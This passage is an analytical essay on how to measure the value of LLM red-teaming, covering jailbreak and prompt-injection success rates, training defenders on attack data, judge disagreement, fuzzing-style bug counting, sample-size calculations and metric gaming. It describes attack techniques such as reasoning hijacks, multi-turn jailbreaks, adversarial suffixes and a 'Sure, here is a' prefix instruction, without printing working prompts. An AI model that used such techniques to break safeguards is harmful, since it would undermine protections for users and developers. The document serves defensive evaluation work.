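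In one set of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, training on data from any of three sources reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 0% or nearly 0%. The results differed more on H-CoT, a test of attempts to hijack a model's reasoning. The success rate was 16% after training on attacks from one source and 30% after training on data from either of the others. The gap is only seven requests out of 50 and could be chance, but the researchers chose the source based on this kind of evidence.

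The finished models did well against X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack that neither training nor selection had used. Its average success rate against four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Of the four leading models tested for comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest rate, at 56.69%. GPT-5.6's robustness to prompt injection therefore doesn't seem to extend to jailbreaks of this kind. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

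Training an attacker and a defender together can work very well, but not reliably. Zheng and colleagues also trained three of the models with MAGIC, which takes this approach. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 80.50% to 16.98% on Qwen3.6-27B, equal to the result from their own system. It fell only from 100% to 78.62% on Ministral-3-14B, and from 98.74% to 97.48% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The system uses new attacks in later rounds, but the experiments include no version that kept using the first round's attacks. They also don't compare strong and weak attacks from the same source. The training method, the mix of data and the amount of training could all change between rounds, so the results support the procedure as a whole but don't show what attack strength contributes.

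### Why strength can start to matter

Renewing the attacks can explain why stronger attackers help in these experiments, even though PISmith's higher success rate brought no clear benefit. Suppose each of the four weaknesses in the earlier model is harder to exploit than the one before. A weaker attacker can exploit only the first two, while a stronger one can exploit all four. Both start with the easiest, and the stronger attacker succeeds more often. As before, later attacks are split evenly among the four weaknesses.

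| Training procedure | After training on the weaker attacker's data | After training on the stronger attacker's data |
|---|---|---|
| Collect attacks once from a fixed model | 1 weakness closed, 75% of later attacks succeed | 1 weakness closed, 75% of later attacks succeed |
| Collect new attacks after each of four repairs | 2 weaknesses closed, 50% of later attacks succeed | 4 weaknesses closed, 0% of later attacks succeed |

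Against a fixed model, a stronger attacker produces more examples of a weakness that the developer could already fix. If the developer repairs the model so that old attacks stop working, the stronger attacker can keep finding new weaknesses after the weaker one has run out. This fits a test in which GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from an agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

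The example assumes that repairs last and that the attacker moves on when a trick fails. Tava's results suggest that an attacker may keep using much the same approach even after its opponent changes. Using several defenders makes a single universal trick less useful, and varied tasks expose weaknesses that may never appear in one setting. Validity checks help keep the attacker from spending its effort on flaws in the grader. Variety doesn't require updating the defender, since PIPETTE-Red, which earned rewards for new strategies, also produced good training data against a fixed model.

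A strong attack also helps only if the defender can learn from it. After reinforcement learning alone, the CHASE defender refused 48% of the prompts that had worked on it, so CHASE then fine-tuned it on its own best refusals. ReSI's reinforcement-learning stage filters prompts much as DAPO does, so it discards attacks that succeed on all eight tries.

The test proposed earlier for difficulty, which matches the strategies in each training set, could also isolate the effect of attacker strength. One set would come from an early version of a trained attacker and the other from a late version. Attackers that supplied neither set would then test the resulting models. Repeating the experiment with new attacks after every round would show whether attacker strength matters more when the attacks are updated as the defender improves.

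Matching the strategies would remove one advantage of a strong attacker, its ability to find strategies a weaker one can't. A second comparison without matching would include that advantage. OpenAI could run a version of this test with less work by using the attacks it has already divided in two. It would train one copy of a model on the weaker half and another on the stronger half, then test both on a third set. It would need to remeasure the attacks' success rates after dividing them, because some attacks will have landed in the stronger half by luck.

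## What a red-team report should measure

A red-team report usually has two kinds of reader. People deciding whether to release a model want to know how easily someone could break it today, while people training the next version want to know which attacks to train on. A high attack success rate (ASR) is a good reason to delay a release, but the training team needs other measurements, which most reports leave out.

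### Judging the present risk

For a release decision, the most useful number is the success rate of the strongest available attacks on the finished system, with its filters and other safeguards switched on. Variety matters less here than in training data, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The attacks must adapt to the model under test, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found that adaptive attackers beat defences tuned to fixed sets of attacks.

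A red-team exercise that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence of safety it provides. If a model fails on 1% of prompts of some kind, 299 independent prompts of that kind will expose at least one failure about 95% of the time. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 prompts to have the same chance of finding a failure.

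A skilled attacker can provide as much evidence of safety as a fixed benchmark with far fewer tries, but only if the attacks work much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% instead of 0.1%. If the campaign breaks 90% of safe models too, failing to break a model provides no evidence that it is safe. A release report should therefore include the attacker's results on reference models, including at least one known to be weak and one known to be robust.

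### Why success rates are hard to compare

Two success rates are comparable only if the researchers measured them in the same way. Counting broken tasks instead of successful attempts can change a ranking, and so can the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

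If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have reached 86%. The actual rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. Readers can see this only if the report gives success rates for several numbers of attempts.

A small attack budget can also make a defence look much better than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a search model to resist attacks that add, delete or swap characters and words. They then attacked the original and trained models with two budgets, counting an attack as successful if it made an irrelevant passage rank first for a query.

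| Search budget | Success before training | Success after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72.16% | 9.28% | 63 points |
| 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.66% | 78.01% | 22 points |

The larger budget allowed 16 times as many candidates and cut the apparent benefit of the same training by about two-thirds. When almost every attack eventually succeeds, the effort it takes can be more informative than the success rate. In another test, milder training lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but the average number of edits rose from 63 to 161.

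Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) attacked seven open models while switching parts of the prompt on and off. One part was an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is a" if the model knew the answer. They tested this instruction on two versions of Zephyr, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). The attack added a string of meaningless text to each harmful request.

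| Prompt | Zephyr with fine-tuning | Zephyr with DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the opening instruction | 95% | 19% | 76 points |
| Without it | 54% | 33% | 21 points |

The instruction made the attack more successful on one version and less successful on the other. A researcher who tested only one form of the prompt could correctly report a gap of either 76 or 21 points, depending on which form they used. Machado and colleagues also reviewed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that only four used statistical tests. By a stricter count, about two used them to check whether success rates vary.

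The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Wan and colleagues had eight automatic evaluators score the same replies to the GCG jailbreak. The attack's success rate was 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation. A human labeller found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The cutoff for success also matters. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only 5s did.

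A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look easier to break than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers break exactly half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge more often counts failed attacks as successes on one system and more often misses successes on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

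The requests themselves may not be harmful. Researchers had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests, they judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Despite these problems, evaluators can detect very large differences between attacks. All eight evaluators in the experiment by Wan and colleagues rated GCG at least 58 points less successful than editing the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. The evaluators are less reliable for the differences of 5 or 10 points that often separate red-teaming methods.

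### Counting bugs instead of crashes

Software testers have faced a similar problem with fuzzing, which involves running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and recording the ones that crash it. One bug can cause many crashes, just as one weakness can allow many successful attacks.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on a small programming tool called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. To count the distinct bugs behind these crashes, they built 812 versions of the tool from its later development history and recorded which fix stopped each crash. If one fix stopped two inputs from crashing the tool, they counted them as the same bug.

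AFL's rule had classed the crashes as "unique", but 57,044 of them came from nine bugs. AFLFast found far more of these crashes than AFL (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066). A developer choosing a fuzzer by its crash count would have greatly overestimated AFLFast's advantage in finding bugs.

Sorting the crashes by the function calls that led to them worked better, but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of the groups also mixed different bugs, so keeping one crash from each group could have missed some bugs. Automatic sorting of red-team attacks can likewise split one weakness into many groups or put different weaknesses in the same group.

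The bugs also varied in how often they appeared, with one accounting for 31,103 inputs and another for only two. Every run found the same three common bugs, and no run found more than five of the others. Red teams could therefore restart their attacker from scratch several times and report which weaknesses each run found.

The fix test could be copied directly by training a model on one group of attacks and seeing which others stop working. This would show which attacks one repair can stop, but people would still need to read examples to decide whether the attacks share a cause. Klees and colleagues relied on fixes that each repaired a single bug, and safety training is rarely that precise. In the damaged models that Zhang and colleagues studied, one refusal was enough to restore safety across many subjects, so this test would have counted all those failures as one weakness.

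*Pipe-Cleaner* (2024) proposes checking such counts with a duplication rate, which is the number of distinct bugs a fuzzer reports divided by the number that people confirm. The ideal rate is 1. If a red team claims 30 weaknesses and an independent reviewer finds 20, the rate is 1.5.

### Measuring the defence gain

Klees and colleagues recommend judging fuzzers mainly by the bugs they find and using code coverage, the share of the program they run, as secondary evidence. For training data, the corresponding main result is how much harder the trained model is to attack. A developer can measure a set's defence gain, which is its training value under fixed conditions, in six steps:

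1. Draw successful attacks at random from each red team and check them by hand until every team has the same number of valid findings, such as 1,000.
2. Train copies of one base model on each set, using the same method, number of steps, ordinary tasks, existing safety data and procedure for writing responses. Train a control copy without the new findings, replacing them with more ordinary tasks.
3. Test every copy on new tasks with whole families of attack that appear in none of the training sets.
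4. Have an adaptive attacker who supplied none of the findings attack every copy from scratch, with the same budget each time.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, drawing a fresh sample of findings each time.
6. Measure how many ordinary tasks each copy completes and how many harmless requests it refuses.

The defence gain is the attack success rate (ASR) against the control copy minus the ASR against the copy trained on the findings. The control is a better comparison than the original model because further training can change a model's robustness even when the data contains no new attacks. Training every copy on the existing safety data also prevents a red team from getting credit for weaknesses that the developer could already fix.

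Training on the same number of findings from each team prevents a team from winning only because it found more. But finding more on the same budget is a real advantage, so a second comparison should give both teams the same budget and train on everything they find. Different teams could win the two comparisons.

Tests should include whole families of attacks that were left out of training, because protection can be very narrow. Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker, a model that puts search results in order, to resist unrelated sentences inserted into a passage. The success rate of those insertions fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of character and word edits rose from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training on the edits instead reduced their success rate to 75.6% and left that of inserted sentences at 23.0%. In both cases, testing only the kind of attack used in training would have shown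 a large gain.

The report should give results for the renewed attack and the held-out families separately, because an adaptive attacker may rediscover strategies from the training sets.

### How many test tasks it takes

Suppose attacks break one trained model on 30% of tasks and another on 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of tasks needed for each model is about

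n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 160 tasks. The table shows the result for other gaps.

| Success rates | Tasks for an 80% chance of detection | Tasks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 53 |
| 30% and 45% | 160 | 214 |
| 30% and 40% | 354 | 473 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 | 1,839 |

He and colleagues compared PISmith with RL-Hammer on 40 task pairs. A test of that size would miss a real difference between success rates of 30% and 45% about seven times in ten, and it is reliable only for gaps of about 30 points or more.

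Attacking both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because attacks on some tasks succeed easily against both models and attacks on others rarely succeed against either. Suppose attacks succeed against only the weaker model on 20% of tasks and against only the stronger one on 5%. A paired test then needs about 85 tasks. If the two models fail independently, pairing doesn't help and the test still needs about 165.

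Similar tasks count for less than their number suggests. If tasks come in groups of m that share a malicious goal, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the number of tasks needed rises from 160 to 448. Writing more malicious goals is therefore better than adding more versions of the same one.

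Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing one run of each model adds a standard error of about 7 points to the difference. Five runs of each reduce that to about 3 points. The variation can be much larger, and was about 20 points for one model in the experiment by Yun and colleagues. To detect a difference of 15 points, a reasonable plan would be at least 200 tasks with different malicious goals and five training runs per set, or more runs if the results vary widely.

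### What to report for each set of findings

A red-team report meant for training should include the number of valid successes, the number of distinct weaknesses, and a discovery curve that shows how quickly new weaknesses were still appearing. It should include how often the attacks work on other models, since the next version may use a new base model. It should also include how much training on the attacks improves the model's defences, how much useful behaviour the model loses, and how much money was spent.

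The table shows how such a report might look for two red teams. The teams and all the numbers are invented.

| Measurement (invented data) | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken, out of 500 | 340 (68%) | 190 (38%) |
| Successes the judge reported | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Valid successes, estimated from a hand-checked sample | 4,800 | 1,380 |
| Distinct weaknesses, sorted by an outside reviewer | 9 | 24 |
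| New weaknesses in the last tenth of valid successes | 0 | 3 |
| Valid successes that also work on another base model | 25% | 55% |
| Adaptive ASR after training on 1,000 findings (control: 60%) | 45% | 30% |
| Defence gain | 15 points | 30 points |
| Ordinary tasks completed (control: 80%) | 78% | 76% |
| Harmless requests refused (control: 4%) | 6% | 7% |
| Cost of the campaign | $20,000 | $45,000 |

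Training on 1,000 of Team D's findings produced twice the defence gain of training on Team C's. With 400 test tasks, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 8 to 22 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. But Team C looks better on the measures that reports usually contain. It broke nearly twice as many tasks and paid about $4 for each valid success, compared with about $33 for Team D.

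Which team is the better choice depends on the developer's budget and safety needs. If valid successes arrived at a steady rate, Team C's 1,000 findings cost about $4,200 and Team D's about $32,600. A developer with $5,000 would get more protection from Team C. Team D is the better choice for a developer who needs the safest possible model, because Team C had stopped finding new weaknesses and more of its attacks would probably add little. That developer would also have to decide whether the extra protection is worth the two-point difference in ordinary tasks.

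Averages over five training runs should come with the individual results, so that readers can see whether one unusual run produced the difference. The report should also include the number of attempts, the judge's instructions and cutoff, and the full prompt format, because others can't repeat the comparison without them.

### What developers and researchers report now

Most red-teaming research measures only attack success. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported success rates, 11 measured the diversity of the attacks and only three measured utility. Their search dates from June 2025 and covers only papers presented as red-teaming, so newer work may do better.

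System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain useful evidence about present risk. The breakdown of results for Claude Opus 4.6 by setting, number of attempts and safeguards is much more informative than a single rate. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes their resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, and reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results help a customer decide how much access to give an agent, but they don't measure how useful any set of attacks was as training data.

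*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from a team at NVIDIA, reports the attacker's success rate and the diversity of its successful attacks. It leaves for future work whether those attacks can improve a model's defences and how they compare with existing safety datasets. The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only 29.35% of the time on new kinds. The gap is partly due to a change of judge, because a language model scored the familiar goals and fixed detection programs scored the new ones. On some new goals the success rate was zero because the prompts had drifted away from what the detector tested for.

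Other recent work already includes parts of the protocol. OpenAI's GPT-Red team, the ReSI developers and He et al. all judged attacks by how well the models trained on them performed. These experiments show that developers can measure defence gain, but the gains aren't comparable because the experiments use different budgets, models and tests.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Under this protocol, comparing two sets of findings and a control, with five runs of each, requires training 15 models. Testing them all against an adaptive attacker who makes up to 250 attempts on each of 200 tasks could take 750,000 attempts. A developer can reduce this work by stopping at the first success on each task, and by rejecting sets with many false successes or obvious duplicates before any training. The full comparison makes most sense when the result will decide a large purchase or the training of a widely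 used model. For smaller decisions, counting valid successes and distinct weaknesses takes less work, though neither count guarantees a defence gain.

Detailed reports could help attackers. A public report can give counts, curves and defence gains without printing working prompts, while the developer receives the attacks privately. Even a list of weaknesses may help an attacker before the developer has fixed them, so the strategy names may need to stay private until then. Secrecy also lets an outside evaluator keep the held-out attacks out of anyone's training data.

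A defence gain also depends on how the developer trained the model. On Qwen3-4B, the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer gave different results under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a single number for each red team would not have shown. Reports should name the training method and, where possible, give separate results for two methods and two base models. If the same red team ranks first each time, a developer using another method has some reason to trust the ranking. If the ranking changes, the developer should use the result from the training setup closest to its own rather than an average.

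Guidelines alone may not change what people report. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023, after Klees and colleagues had explained how to test fuzzers properly. Many of the papers skipped the recommended statistical tests, and researchers took the advice to run enough trials to mean anything from three to 20. Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce eight of the papers and couldn't fully confirm the claims. A company that buys red-teaming services has more influence than a guideline, because it can make the measurements a condition of payment.

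People will also game any measure that decides who gets paid. Fuzzing researchers often show a new tool's value by counting the CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) credited to it. Schloegel and colleagues found that this led researchers to request and receive CVEs of questionable quality. Similarly, red teams paid for distinct weaknesses could split one weakness into several, and teams paid for defence gain could tailor their attacks to the families they expect in the test.

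An outside evaluator can make the test harder to game by choosing the held-out families in secret, changing them regularly and sorting the weaknesses without knowing which team found them. Measuring the model's performance on ordinary tasks as well as its security removes the reward for data that teaches it to refuse everything. A red team might still learn what a particular evaluator tends to choose, so the buyer should occasionally pay a different attacker to test the finished model. If that attacker succeeds much more often than the report's results suggested, the evaluator needs to change the test.
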